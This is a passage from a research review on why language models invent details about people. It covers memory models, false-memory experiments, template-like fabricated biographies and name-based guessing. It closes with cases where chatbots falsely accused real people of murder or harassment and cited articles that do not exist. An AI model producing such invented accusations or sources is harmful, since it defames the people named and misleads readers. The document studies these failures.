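In *Retrieving General and Specific Information from Stored Knowledge of Specifics*, McClelland (1981) showed one way to get typical answers without storing a schema. He built a small network representing 27 members of two fictional gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. It has one unit for each person and one for each name, gang, age group, education level, marital status and occupation. Each person's unit has two-way connections to the units for that person's attributes, so activating either end activates the other. Units for mutually exclusive attributes, such as "burglar" and "bookie", suppress each other.

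Lance is a Jet. If you remove the connection between him and his occupation, the network can still answer a question about it:

1. Activating the name "Lance" activates his person unit, which activates "Jet", "20s", "junior high school" and "married".
2. These attributes activate the units of other people who share them.
3. Those people activate their own occupations. The occupation with the most support suppresses the others.

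| Person | Gang | Age | Education | Marital status | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lance | Jets | 20s | junior high | married | connection removed |
| John | Jets | 20s | junior high | married | burglar |
| Jim | Jets | 20s | junior high | divorced | burglar |
| George | Jets | 20s | junior high | divorced | burglar |
| Al | Jets | 30s | junior high | married | burglar |

The people most like Lance are all burglars, so the network fills in "burglar" as his occupation too, which is called default assignment. The answer is right, but the network would have given the same one if Lance had been a bookie.

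Minsky's frames also supply default values, but someone has to enter them beforehand. In McClelland's network, the default depends on which other people share the person's known attributes, so a married Jet and an unmarried Shark can get different answers. This resembles how a language model names a typical programmer's employer when asked where an unfamiliar programmer works. The network's behavior also fits Zucchet and colleagues' suggestion that a model may answer a question about an unfamiliar person with a value it learned for someone else.

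The network already had a unit for Lance, however, and stored four of his attributes. Nobody can ask it about someone who isn't in the network, because that person has no name unit to activate. A language model accepts any name and can complete a biography from whatever the name and the rest of the prompt suggest.

### Word lists in a prompt

Several researchers have given the DRM task to language models. They put the word lists in the prompt, so these experiments test how well a model uses the text it is given.

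De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave six open models 12 word lists in one message. In the next 168 messages, they asked whether particular words had been on any list. They repeated the test with 30 versions of the prompt.

| Model | Errors on critical lures | Errors on other words not on the lists |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20% | 0% |
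| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 32% | 33% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

People accept about 70% of the lures on these lists. The larger models almost never accepted them, and their answers did not get worse as the conversation continued. Qwen2 7B made many errors, but it made no more of them on the lures than on unrelated words, so it was not making the human mistake. Only Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed a clear effect of the theme, and the effect was much weaker than in people.

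Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, were more positive about the similarity, but their evidence is weak. They gave GPT-4.1 a list of 120 words from eight DRM lists. It recognised every word it had been given and wrongly accepted 11% of the lures, compared with 5% of other unstudied words. The researchers call this highly consistent with the human effect, although people accept most lures. The other two models they tested, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, rejected every lure.

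Their most informative result comes from another test, in which they gave GPT-4.1 a long list that paired invented objects with invented locations. Each object appeared with between one and 20 different locations. They then asked the model about pairs from the list and about false pairs that combined an object from one entry with a location from another.

GPT-4.1 recognised nearly all the real pairs of objects and locations, however many locations an object had. But it also accepted false pairs, which combined familiar objects and locations in new ways. It accepted 17% of these when each object had one location, and 53% when each had 20. False acceptances also rose from 13% to 65% during the test as the conversation grew longer.

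People show a similar pattern, called the fan effect, when they learn many facts about the same thing. The pattern also resembles Olmo 3's notes on Simon Willison, which linked a familiar programmer to a familiar AI company. The comparison is limited because GPT-4.1 accepted combinations the researchers suggested, while Olmo 3 produced its own.

### False memories in embeddings

One set of results does come close to the human rate, but it comes from an embedding model, a different kind of program that search engines use to find relevant documents. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) converted all the words of 24 DRM lists and counted a word as remembered if it was similar enough to the studied words. They set the threshold at the point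 where no unrelated word passed.

At this threshold, 14 of the 24 lures (58%) passed. Ray Barman and colleagues compare this with a human rate of about 55%, which is how often Roediger and McDermott's participants recalled the lure without a prompt. The embedding test is closer to recognition, though, because it checks one word at a time, and people accepted at least 72% of the lures in recognition tests. The pass rate also changes with the threshold, although lures passed more often than unrelated words over a wide range of thresholds.

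So the close numerical match is less impressive than it seems, but the explanation may still be right. Any system that arranges words by meaning will place "sleep" near "bed" and "rest". If the system measures familiarity only by closeness, it will mistake related words for words it has seen.

Another of their experiments may be more relevant to facts about people. Human memory retention falls roughly as t⁻ᵇ, where *t* is the time since learning and *b* is about 0.5. In their simulation, *b* was only 0.009 when nothing competed with the stored facts. With 10,000 other items in the memory, it rose to 0.46, even though the items faded with time in the same way, so crowding caused most of the forgetting. Zucchet and colleagues suggested that crowding also makes a model worse at detecting a missing name as it learns more names.

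### Why a prompt isn't the same as training

The chat models resisted the lures because the lists were in the prompt. A transformer's attention heads can compare a test word with every earlier word in the conversation, and Cao and colleagues note that some heads specialise in finding an earlier match and copying what followed it. People in a DRM experiment can't look back at the list, which De Langis and colleagues admit makes the comparison of memory inherently flawed.

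When someone asks a model about a village doctor without giving it any documents, it must rely on its weights. Good performance on lists in a prompt, which a model can look back at, therefore gives no reason to expect that it will resist typical falsehoods about people. Likewise, if a model accepted a lure in a prompt, that would not explain why it invents a biography.

A closer equivalent of the DRM task would put the counterpart of the word list in the training data. Researchers could train a model on biographies that mention a person's laboratory, chemistry degree and prize for a new polymer, but never state the person's occupation. They could then ask for the occupation of that person and of someone the model has never read about. If the model said "chemist" in the first case, it would be making the human error of remembering something that was only implied. If it gave a specific occupation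 in the second case, it would be inventing a detail about an unfamiliar person, which is the kind of error this report examines.

The embedding experiment shows that closeness of meaning can produce false recognition, but it doesn't replace such a test, because the program doesn't write answers and has no way to decline to answer.

### Knowing that you don't know

If you ask people for the birthday of someone they have never heard of, most will say at once that they don't know. This speed is puzzling, because searching everything they know should take longer than finding an answer. Kolers and Palef (1976), in *Knowing Not*, and Glucksberg and McCloskey (1981), in *Decisions About Ignorance*, studied how people do it.

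Glucksberg and McCloskey proposed that when people are asked a question, they first check whether they know anything relevant. If they find nothing, they quickly answer "don't know". If they find something, they examine it to see whether it answers the question, which takes longer. In one experiment, people learned explicitly that certain facts were unknown. They were then slower to say "don't know" about these facts than about ones they had learned nothing about, as the theory predicts.

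The features for familiar and unfamiliar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku resemble the first, quick check. Andrej Karpathy's name passed that check, but the model then named the wrong paper. A careful person would also have checked whether they really knew a title. Other models use the first check less well, as Galeone and colleagues found with Gemma.

People therefore do better than some models when asked about complete strangers, probably more because they act on their ignorance than because they are better at detecting it. They are less reliable when they remember part of something, as the office and word-list experiments show.

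People's advantage also depends on being free to say that they don't know. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) removed that option by having a non-expert write answers from memory to 212 questions on subjects such as finance, medicine and programming, including questions the person couldn't answer. The false answers averaged 57 words, about as long as the correct ones.

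Many of these answers would be hard to distinguish from a chatbot's. When asked about an American retirement account, the person invented a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and compulsory payments from the age of 65, using only terms that belong in a text about pensions. When asked about GROUP BY, a database command that combines rows with the same value, the person described a way of dividing work between computers. The answer still covered what the command was, how it worked and when to use it, as a manual would. Marín calls this template-filling, because the answers had the right structure but the wrong details.

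The evidence comes from one person, and none of the question categories was biography, but it suggests that a person who must answer will also combine a familiar format with plausible contents. Instructions affect models' answers too, as Lu and colleagues' tests with invented subjects showed.

The remaining difference between people and models is what they do by default. Even without any instruction on how to answer, three of the four models in those tests answered many of the questions. Few people would say which instrument a stranger plays unless pressed.

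### Is clinical confabulation a closer parallel?

Some researchers prefer to compare models with patients who confabulate. According to *Confabulation dynamics in a reservoir computer* (2025), confabulation occurs in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder often linked to alcohol abuse, and in Alzheimer's disease. Mild or "provoked" confabulation may only embellish a real memory, while "fantastic" confabulation can replace one entirely.

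The comparison with human memory avoids a problem with the term "hallucination", which means perceiving something that isn't there. A model doesn't do that when it gives a false birthday. According to Kim and colleagues, 40% of researchers in one survey preferred "fabrication", while others have argued for "confabulation".

Kim and colleagues find the clinical term useful because it points to absent or inaccessible memories as the cause. Patients resemble models in that both give specific answers when the necessary information is missing. The participants in the Helen Keller study are a weaker match because they had plenty of true information about her.

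Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confabulation* that people confabulate to make a coherent story out of incomplete information, and that language models do much the same. They tested this with a program trained to recognise stories, which scored each text between 0 and 1. In three collections of dialogue, hallucinated replies scored higher on average than true ones.

| Collection | Hallucinated replies | True replies | Who wrote the replies |
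|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.62 | 0.52 | people |
| BEGIN | 0.66 | 0.56 | people and older models |
| HaluEval | 0.66 | 0.64 | ChatGPT (hallucinated replies) |

The table supports the argument about people better than the one about models. The replies in FaithDial came from people in conversation, and HaluEval, the only collection with hallucinations from a modern chatbot, shows the smallest difference. Marín also notes that researchers asked ChatGPT to write HaluEval's false answers, so these answers may differ from its ordinary errors.

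Models also differ from patients who confabulate. A patient has usually lost memories, or access to them, and often confabulates about their own life, whereas a model never had a memory of the village doctor to lose. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) stresses that patients sincerely believe what they say, and suggests only a structural similarity with models. A false biography shows that a model assigned high probability to certain words, which is weak evidence that it believes them in anything like the way a patient does.

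Healthy people also confabulate, in the broader sense of the word. The same work cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 research, in which participants gave plausible reasons for preferring one item to another, but those reasons had not determined their choice. They had no access to the real causes and gave an answer that made sense, as a model does when asked about an obscure person.

The strongest reason to doubt the clinical parallel is that some models stop confabulating easily. Many theories of confabulation hold that patients can no longer check what their memory supplies, so giving them permission to say "I don't know" would probably not solve the problem. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, giving models that permission made confabulations rare. The models evidently had some ability to recognise what they didn't know, but the original request had not led them to use it.

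Clinical confabulation therefore describes the finished answer well, but it is doubtful that the two have the same cause. A model that can abstain but is asked for a biography is more like Marín's participant, a healthy person who had to write something. Default assignment and the Bayesian account better explain why the details that person or model supplies tend to be typical.

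## Do fabricated biographies follow predictable templates?

A fabricated biography can be predictable in three ways. It may cover the usual categories of information for its genre, it may fill them with details an outsider could guess, and several models may give the same details. The evidence is fairly strong for the categories and mixed for the details. Different models seem to give the same kind of detail in a category more often than the same specific detail. Many of the studies used requests for fiction or invented subjects, which limits what they can show about real people.

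### The frame holds and the details go wrong

In *HalluEntity*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) located the errors in 157 biographies of real people written by ChatGPT. They started from FActScore's fact-by-fact labels, had GPT-4o match each fact to the words that expressed it, and corrected the result by hand. In the sentence "Lanny Flaherty is an American actor born on December 18, 1949", for example, they marked "American" as right and the date as wrong.

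| Words in the biographies | Share that belonged to a false detail |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 36% |
| Common nouns | 34% |
| Proper nouns | 31% |
| Adjectives | 29% |
| Names of people | 13% |
| Prepositions and similar words | 12% |
| First six words of a sentence | 9% |
| Middle of a sentence | 25% |
| Last six words of a sentence | 36% |

We would expect this pattern from a model that has learned a stock sentence containing a name, nationality, occupation, date and place, and that guesses some of these details. But the method also produces part of the pattern. The first words of a sentence often include the person's name, which the prompt supplied, and a preposition can only count as false if it belongs to a false detail. English sentences also tend to put dates and places near the end, so a word's position may matter less than the kind of detail that usually appears there.

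The wording of a sentence can largely determine how a model completes it. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) examined masked language models, an older type that fills in blanks. The researchers compared the models' probabilities for the answer when the subject was named ("Dante was born in") and when it was hidden ("someone was born in"). For most types of fact, the two sets of probabilities were closely correlated. They call this "guided guessing", because the sentence sets the range of likely answers and the subject shifts it only moderately.

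Those models had stored much less about famous people than current ones have. But when a current model has stored nothing about someone, it similarly has to generate details from only the name and the rest of the prompt.

Models can also fill a slot when no true answer exists. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave models the beginning of a list of 25 manga by "Haru Tanemura", an invented artist, and similar lists about other invented subjects. Pythia models never abstained. Those with fewer than a billion weights fabricated about 15% of their answers and often repeated an earlier item instead, while the larger ones fabricated over 30%.

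A weak model may recognise what kind of detail comes next but run out of details to give, while a stronger one can keep producing new ones. The Pythia models were unlikely to abstain because they were only continuing a numbered list. On lists about real subjects, the chat version of Llama 3 70B more often stopped early or changed topic.

### What a name gives away

Even an unfamiliar name contains clues about the person. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) asked BERT, an early Google model, to complete the sentence "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in". Its five most likely answers were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna, with Rome and Florence tied for first. Florence is correct, but anyone who recognised the name as Italian might have produced the same list.

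*E-BERT* (2019) tried to separate such guesses from knowledge. For example, Daniel Ceccaldi was a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. If a model gives Italian as his native language, its correct answers about other people may be guesses too. The researchers asked BERT about first names and surnames separately, and discarded a question if the correct answer was among the top three guesses for either. This removed 63% of the questions about which language a person used, 58% of those about native language and 56% of those about nationality. Allowing three guesses is generous, but the results show how often a model could answer correctly without knowing who the person was.

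*Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) found that large language models predict nationality from names substantially better than neural networks built for the task. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) attributes this advantage to the world knowledge that language models acquire in pretraining. A nationality also narrows down birthplace, first language and university, so the invented details are consistent with each other, even if they all depend on the same initial guess.

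Models may also infer in the other direction, guessing a name from other details about a person. *NameBERT* (2026) used the 1,041 SimpleQA questions whose answer is a person's name. GPT-4o answered 34% of them correctly. A classifier sorted the correct answers and GPT-4o's wrong ones into 12 groups by the names' likely origin, and the two distributions largely matched. GPT-4o therefore doesn't seem to replace Japanese names with English ones on a large scale.

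This comparison uses totals, however. The totals could have matched just as well if GPT-4o had given English names for questions about Japan and Japanese names for questions about England. Checking whether each wrong name came from the same group as the right one would be more informative.

The most relevant studies of name-based inference concern ordinary people. For *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) built a tool that lets people check what a model associates with their name. The tool uses short sentences that link the name to a possible value, in up to five phrasings, and looks for values that the model consistently favours. It covers 50 features, including date of birth, occupation and phone number. Staufer and Morehouse used it to audit eight models and ran studies with EU residents.

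A follow-up, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), reports two studies with 458 participants in total. GPT-4o predicted 11 of the 50 features with at least 60% accuracy for everyday people.

That result doesn't mean that GPT-4o had stored facts about the participants, since a name often indicates a person's sex and first language. To show stored knowledge, its accuracy on each feature would have to exceed its accuracy for people with similar names about whom it knows nothing. GPT-4o scored below 60% on the other 39 features, so a name is evidently not enough to reliably infer most biographical details.

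### Reference letters for Kelly and Joseph

A name can also affect the tone of what a model invents. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for reference letters for two 22-year-old students at the same university. The letters described Kelly as a "well-liked member" of the academic community and Joseph as a "natural leader" who had taken part in engineering clubs. The prompts included nothing about either student's character or interests.

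Across 120 such letters, the odds that ChatGPT used "agentic" words, which present someone as assertive or influential, were 1.18 times as high for men as for women. The odds for "communal" words, which are about helping and getting on with others, were 0.91 times as high for men as for women. The odds for words about professionalism did not differ.

In the main experiment, Wan and colleagues swapped the names and genders in biographies adapted from Wikipedia to create male and female versions of the same career. They then collected 6,028 letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca, an early open model. Both models wrote a higher share of agentic sentences for men. ChatGPT's letters for men were also more positive, and Alpaca's were more formal. The differences in formality for ChatGPT and positivity for Alpaca were weaker (p = 0.07 for each). Because the careers were otherwise the same, this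 is good evidence that a name and a pronoun can change how a model describes someone.

The study by Wan and colleagues is weaker evidence about invented content in particular. They used a program to pick out every sentence in the letters that didn't follow from the biography, then tested whether these invented sentences scored higher than the complete letters for men and lower for women.

| Quality | ChatGPT: higher for men? | ChatGPT: lower for women? | Alpaca: higher for men? | Alpaca: lower for women? |
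|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | yes | no | no | yes |
| Positivity | yes | no | yes | no |
| Agency | no | yes | no | yes |

The tests were one-sided, and every "no" in the table has a p-value of 0.99 or 1.00, which means that the difference ran clearly the other way. For both men and women, the invented sentences in ChatGPT's and Alpaca's letters were therefore more positive and less agentic than the complete letters. They were also more formal in ChatGPT's letters and less formal in Alpaca's. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the models amplify gender bias when they invent things.

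So these tests mostly show what invented sentences in reference letters are like, whoever the letter is about. Reference letters have a place for praise such as "a joy to work with", which is rare in biographies, and the models supplied it. To find out whether the inventions depend on gender, researchers would need to compare the invented sentences about men directly with those about women. Wan and colleagues give examples that differ in the expected way, with an "easygoing nature" for a woman and "natural talent" for a man, but they selected those examples by hand.

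### Predictable is not the same as typical

If a model always filled a slot with the most common value in the population, its inventions would be both predictable and typical. If it favoured a value that is rare in life, they would be predictable but not typical. Studies of fiction that models were asked to write show that this happens.

Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, asked the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 1,000 times for a random biography of a fictional, notable person. They also fine-tuned two versions of the model to make its choices more varied, one on unrelated random choices, such as naming a fruit or an African country, and the other on 210 balanced sets of biographical details. The table shows the most common value for each biographical detail and how often it appeared in 1,000 biographies.

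| Slot | Original Llama 2 | Trained on unrelated choices | Trained on balanced details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | Nightingale, 117 | Nightingale, 16 | Kim, 17 |
| Gender | female, 966 | female, 762 | female, 487 |
| Birth year | 1985, 764 | 1985, 211 | 1921, 39 |
| Birthplace | Paris, 305 | Mumbai, 35 | Choloma, 16 |
| Profession | astronaut, 211 | astronaut, 96 | architect, 140 |

Someone who had seen the second column could correctly guess the birth year in a new biography about three times out of four. But a list of real notable people would not be almost all women or one-fifth astronauts. The surnames Llama 2 used most often also included Nova and Stardust, which few real people have.

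The fine-tuned versions produced a wider range of birthplaces than the original model. Training on fruits and countries can't have taught the model new birthplaces, so the original must already have been able to produce them but rarely did.

Names in fiction are just as unrepresentative. When Zhang and colleagues asked Gemma for a random English first name, it returned "Anya" about 40% of the time, although the name didn't appear in their sample of American babies. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) compared the names that 19 models gave their characters with official birth records or name registers. In English, Spanish and German, none of the models' five most frequent names was among the five most popular real ones. French had one overlap, Leo, which accounted for 16.6% of the characters but 0.7% of registered births.

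Current models asked for a story with little direction often write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traced this habit in OLMo 3 to a small set of stories in its post-training data. Only about 3,053 of the 78,958 stories there contained any of 11 unusual words associated with such tales. Those stories made up less than one in a million of all the documents the model was trained on, yet they strongly influenced what it wrote. The study concludes that models don't simply copy the dominant patterns in their training text, and suggests that post-training may favour stories with safe subject matter.

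These findings count against a simple version of the statistical account, in which a model fills every gap with whatever is most frequent in its training text. That account describes pretraining, but post-training can evidently replace a common default with a rare one. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed that Michael Batkin, who does not exist, plays pickleball, which is not the most likely sport.

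However, the findings may not apply fully to real people. Writers of fiction often choose unusual names on purpose, and someone who asks for a "notable" character may well want an astronaut. When a user asks about a real person, the name is already given, and it limits what would sound believable. Space travel would be much less plausible in an obituary of a retired shopkeeper.

### Do different models invent the same things?

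Models agree more often than chance would predict when they can choose from a list. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Imagination*, had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about nonexistent concepts in 17 college subjects and mark one of the four options as correct. When all the models then answered these questions, they chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

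In another version, the model writing the question first wrote a textbook paragraph about its invented concept. The answering models never saw this paragraph, but they matched the marked answer 86% of the time.

Part of the explanation is how models write questions. When they wrote questions after a textbook paragraph, the answer marked correct was usually the longest of the four. For most of these models, always picking the longest option would have been right more than half the time, but well under 86% of the time. The researchers guessed at 340 of the questions and did much worse than the models. Choosing the option to which a model assigned the highest probability as text worked no better than human guessing.

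Recent base models such as Mistral 7B could match the answers, although older models such as GPT-NeoX 20B couldn't. This suggests the agreement doesn't depend on training a model as an assistant. Zhou and colleagues point out that these models' developers used similar data and methods. When asked whether a made-up concept was real, the models also often answered that it wasn't, but they still answered the question about it, much as some models did in PhantomBench.

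However, choosing one of four options is far easier than producing the same answer independently. The test also covered subjects such as physics and law, not people, but questions about imaginary short stories gave similar results.

Models differ more when they invent freely. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked 20 models from three companies for fictional experts, using 30 differently worded prompts for each type of request. The table shows the highest rate they found in each family.

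| Family | Most frequent expert | Share of replies about one expert | Usual partner | Share of replies about two experts that named both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Elena Vasquez | 67% | Marcus Chen | 23% |
| Gemini | Aris Thorne | 93% | Lena Petrova | 37% |
| GPT | Elara Voss | 23% | none | – |

Each model family had its own favourite name, so one family's habits don't predict another's. The favourites also change over time. Elena Vasquez appeared in two thirds of replies from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, but in only 6% from Sonnet 4.6. Brzozowski and Chung take this as evidence that the developer deliberately suppressed the name, but a change in the training data could have had the same effect.

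They also argue that the models invent pairs of people together more often than chance would explain. The evidence for this is stronger for some models than for others. Claude Opus 4 used Vasquez in 37% of its replies about two experts and Chen in 27%. If the names were independent, both would appear in about 10% of replies, but they appeared together in 20%. Claude Sonnet 4 named the pair most often, in 23% of replies, but chance would produce 18%, a difference of one or two replies out of 30. If invented details in ordinary biographies are linked in a similar way, one will help to predict the next.

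A single model version can invent the same detail every time it is given the same role. Brzozowski and Chung cite a test by Jochen Voss in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked 100 times to name a software developer and chose Marcus Chen every time.

The three chatbots' answers about Adam Kalai's dissertation show a similar mix of agreement and disagreement about a real person. Together, these results suggest that models draw on a similar range of plausible answers, but that each selects from it in its own way.

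Fiction written on request can also end up in the factual record. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 papers on Zenodo, an open research repository run by CERN, attributed to nonexistent journals. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. A model trained on those pages could later describe her as a real scientist, repeating a falsehood from its training text rather than inventing one.

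### Inventions about real people

*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* is the most detailed record of what models have invented about one real person. In 2025, its author used several OpenAI models to draft a book of 366 short entries about her life, each built around an anecdote and a lesson. The models received a template, two example entries and a quotation for each day, but not her personal records. A year later, an AI auditor compared the main scene in each entry with her memoirs, talks and other documents.

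The auditor could confirm the scene in only 12 entries. In 227, it found a real setting or person but an invented scene, and in 108 it found no connection to her records. The remaining 19 contradicted the records. An unconfirmed scene may still be true, since no archive covers a whole life.

The models repeatedly made some of the same false claims, including that she had children, was an ocean sailor, and had been in a car accident as an adult. At least two of these resemble facts: she had lived on a sailboat in Mexico and had been in a serious car accident as a teenager. The models seem to have developed true details in conventional ways, though the study didn't test this.

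The study describes these recurring claims as attractors that the models kept returning to. But it found them in at most 31 of the 366 entries, and one of its nine themes turned out to be true. Most of the unconfirmed scenes didn't belong to any recurring theme. Someone who knew the template could have predicted that an entry would contain a poignant moment from her career, but usually not which one.

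Newer models did no better with the same instructions. On a sample of 60 days, neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Sonnet 5 produced any scene that could be confirmed. Other AI raters almost always agreed with the auditor on whether a scene was confirmed, but they often disagreed on how to classify the rest, so the distinction between an invented scene in a real setting and a complete invention is unreliable. The results also involve only one woman and a template that required an anecdote every day, so the slots were predictable from the start.

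The details that fill a template can change between attempts, even when the person and the model stay the same. Daniel Russell, a computer scientist who worked at Google, asked ChatGPT-4 for a 500-word biography of himself and found it about half correct. When he asked again for an accurate version with citations, the result was no better, but many of the claims had changed. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, replied that it didn't have enough information about him.

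Invented details that change from one biography to the next may still be statistically predictable. For example, a model may name different universities for the same person but always draw from the same five. Testing this requires repeating each request many times, because one or two biographies per person can't reveal the pattern.

### How to test the question directly

No published study appears to have tested whether fabricated biographies of unknown people can be predicted from name and genre alone. Staufer and Morehouse come closest because they start from the names of ordinary people, but their tool checks separate features rather than complete biographies. Other studies have done parts of such a test. Wan and colleagues swapped names while keeping the career the same, and Zhang and colleagues measured how widely the fillers varied.

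A direct test could combine these parts as follows:

1. Draw several hundred combinations of first name and surname from the registers of different countries, balanced by sex and generation. Keep only those that never occur in a searchable training text, such as that of Olmo 3.
2. Ask for a biography of every person in every genre, for example a conference bio, an obituary, a reference letter and a news report. Because each name appears in each genre, researchers can separate the effects of the two. (News reports may produce false accusations, so the results would need careful handling.)
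3. Present the person as real, and repeat each request at least 20 times with several models. Run the whole test once with permission to say "I don't know" and once without, and count abstentions separately.
4. List the slots in each reply, in order, and compare them with texts of the same genre by human writers.
5. Use half of the names to build a program that predicts fillers from name and genre, then test it on the other half.
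6. Compare the fillers with the lives of real people who have similar names and appear in the same genre.

The last two steps serve different purposes. For example, suppose 50% of the people in a town's obituaries were teachers, 30% farmers and 20% nurses, and three models write obituaries for unknown residents. For each model, the prediction program always guesses the occupation that model uses most.

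| Occupations the model invents | Fillers predicted correctly | Distance from the real shares |
|---|---|---|
| 50% teachers, 30% farmers, 20% nurses | 50% | 0 nats |
| always a teacher | 100% | 0.69 nats |
| always a nurse | 100% | 1.61 nats |

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Zhang and colleagues also use:

D = Σ m ln(m / p)

where *m* is the share of an occupation in the model's obituaries and *p* is its share in the real ones. The model that always writes "teacher" and the one that always writes "nurse" are equally predictable, but "nurse" is a much less typical choice. A study that reported only the prediction rate would miss this difference. If a model invents an occupation that nobody in the town had, such as astronaut, *D* becomes infinite, so researchers would need to count those cases separately, along with fillers of the wrong type.

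Agreement between models also needs to be compared with a baseline. Two models that independently sample occupations according to the town's real shares will agree 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Only agreement above that level would show that the models share tendencies beyond matching the population.

Researchers could also add a detail that doesn't fit the usual picture. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), which studies the profiles that models make up about their users, includes characters designed for this purpose. One is Derek Park, a kindergarten teacher who knits, lifts weights competitively and listens to death metal. If a model were given the detail about weightlifting and still made the rest of Park's life that of a conventional teacher, it would be relying more on the schema than on the evidence about him.

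The same work separates guesses based on a stereotype from free invention, as a direct test would also have to. It counts the claim that a software engineer has a modern, functional apartment as a stereotype. It counts the claim that a rock climber with a cat is looking for an adventurous partner as a fabrication, although many people would call that a stereotype too. A prediction program would make the distinction less subjective, because a stereotype should be predictable from the information the model had about the person, and a free invention should not.

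A model may treat invented names differently from the names of real people it has barely read about, so the test should also include some real people who agree to take part and whose lives are recorded mainly offline. On present evidence, the program would probably do best on nationality, language and region of birth, which a name often suggests, and worst on exact dates and the names of relatives, which are hard to guess from either the name or the genre.

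## Why do some fabrications accuse people of crimes?

Chatbots have accused real people of murder, child abuse and embezzlement that never happened or that someone else committed. The accusations often read like newspaper crime reports, which suggests that models have a template for them. But only one of the well-known cases clearly involves a person the model had little information about, and some of the others probably have different causes.

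### A father in Trondheim

In August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) to the Norwegian data protection authority reproduces the whole answer. (noyb is an Austrian privacy organisation that represents him.)

| Slot | ChatGPT's filler | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| Home town | Trondheim | correct |
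| Children | three sons | correct |
| Victims | two of the sons, aged 7 and 10 | invented, but the age gap is close to a real one |
| Discovery | in a pond near their home, December 2020 | invented |
| Verdict | guilty of two murders and an attempted murder | invented; nobody has ever accused him of a crime |
| Sentence | 21 years | invented, but the usual maximum in Norway |
| Reaction | the town and the nation were shocked | invented |

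A news report about a killing in a family would cover much the same points, and it might also end with a remark about mental health, as ChatGPT did. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that noyb checked newspaper archives for a real case behind the story and found none. That makes confusion with another man unlikely.

One possible reason a model would accuse a man it has no information about of murder is that the people in its training text are not a fair sample of the population. Newspapers write about politicians and footballers for many reasons, but they often name a private person only because of a crime, an accident or a death. Suppose one adult in 10,000 has killed someone, but killers make up one in 100 of the private people whom newspapers name. A model that learned about private people from newspapers would then overestimate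 the chance that a private person is a killer by a factor of 100. The question "Who is...?" also implies that there is something to tell. ChatGPT's answer began by saying that Holmen "gained attention due to a tragic event", which would be a reason for someone to ask about him. Nobody has tested this explanation.

The correct details are harder to explain. Suppose 4% of Norwegian men come from Trondheim and 2% have exactly three children, all boys. A guess based only on Holmen's nationality would get both right about once in 1,250 tries. That is unlikely for any one man, but a great many people have looked themselves up, and those who find a close match are more likely to complain. A simpler explanation is that Holmen may have already mentioned his family or his town, since Silicon UK reports that he asked his question "amongst a string of other prompts".

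### Questions that ask for a culprit

ChatGPT made up a sexual harassment accusation against Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, in response to a question that didn't mention him. In 2023, Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools. According to TheBlaze's *Prominent legal scholar warns of AI risks after ChatGPT creates fictitious accusation*, he requested at least five examples, with quotes from newspaper articles.

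Turley was the fourth example. The College Fix's *ChatGPT makes up stories to accuse professors of sexual misconduct* reproduces the entry, in which he teaches at Georgetown University and a former student accuses him of harassment on a law school trip to Alaska. The entry quotes a *Washington Post* article of 21 March 2018. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment; is libel suit possible?* reports that Turley has never taken students on such a trip, that nobody has accused him of harassing a student, and that the article doesn't exist. ChatGPT got his name and profession right, and the university it wrongly named has a law school in the same city as his own.

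Turley later said that three of the five stories were clearly false, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Falsely Accused Me Of Sexually Harassing A Student*. If a model can recall only two real cases and has to give five, it has to invent the other three. The request calls for accused law professors, so the model presents Turley as one. Well-known people are more likely to be named in this kind of error, because a model is more likely to produce a name that appears often in its training data.

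In *ChatGPT Has a Sexual Harassment Problem* (2023), the ethicist Palacios-González found the same thing with philosophers. Palacios-González asked ChatGPT which British philosophers had been accused of sexual harassment, then varied the country and the discipline. The lists mixed people who had faced public accusations with people who had not, including some of the most famous philosophers alive. ChatGPT also invented dismissals, a public letter and links to news sites, and it kept supplying names when asked for more. A colleague who asked a similar question got a different list, and nobody on it had faced a public accusation.

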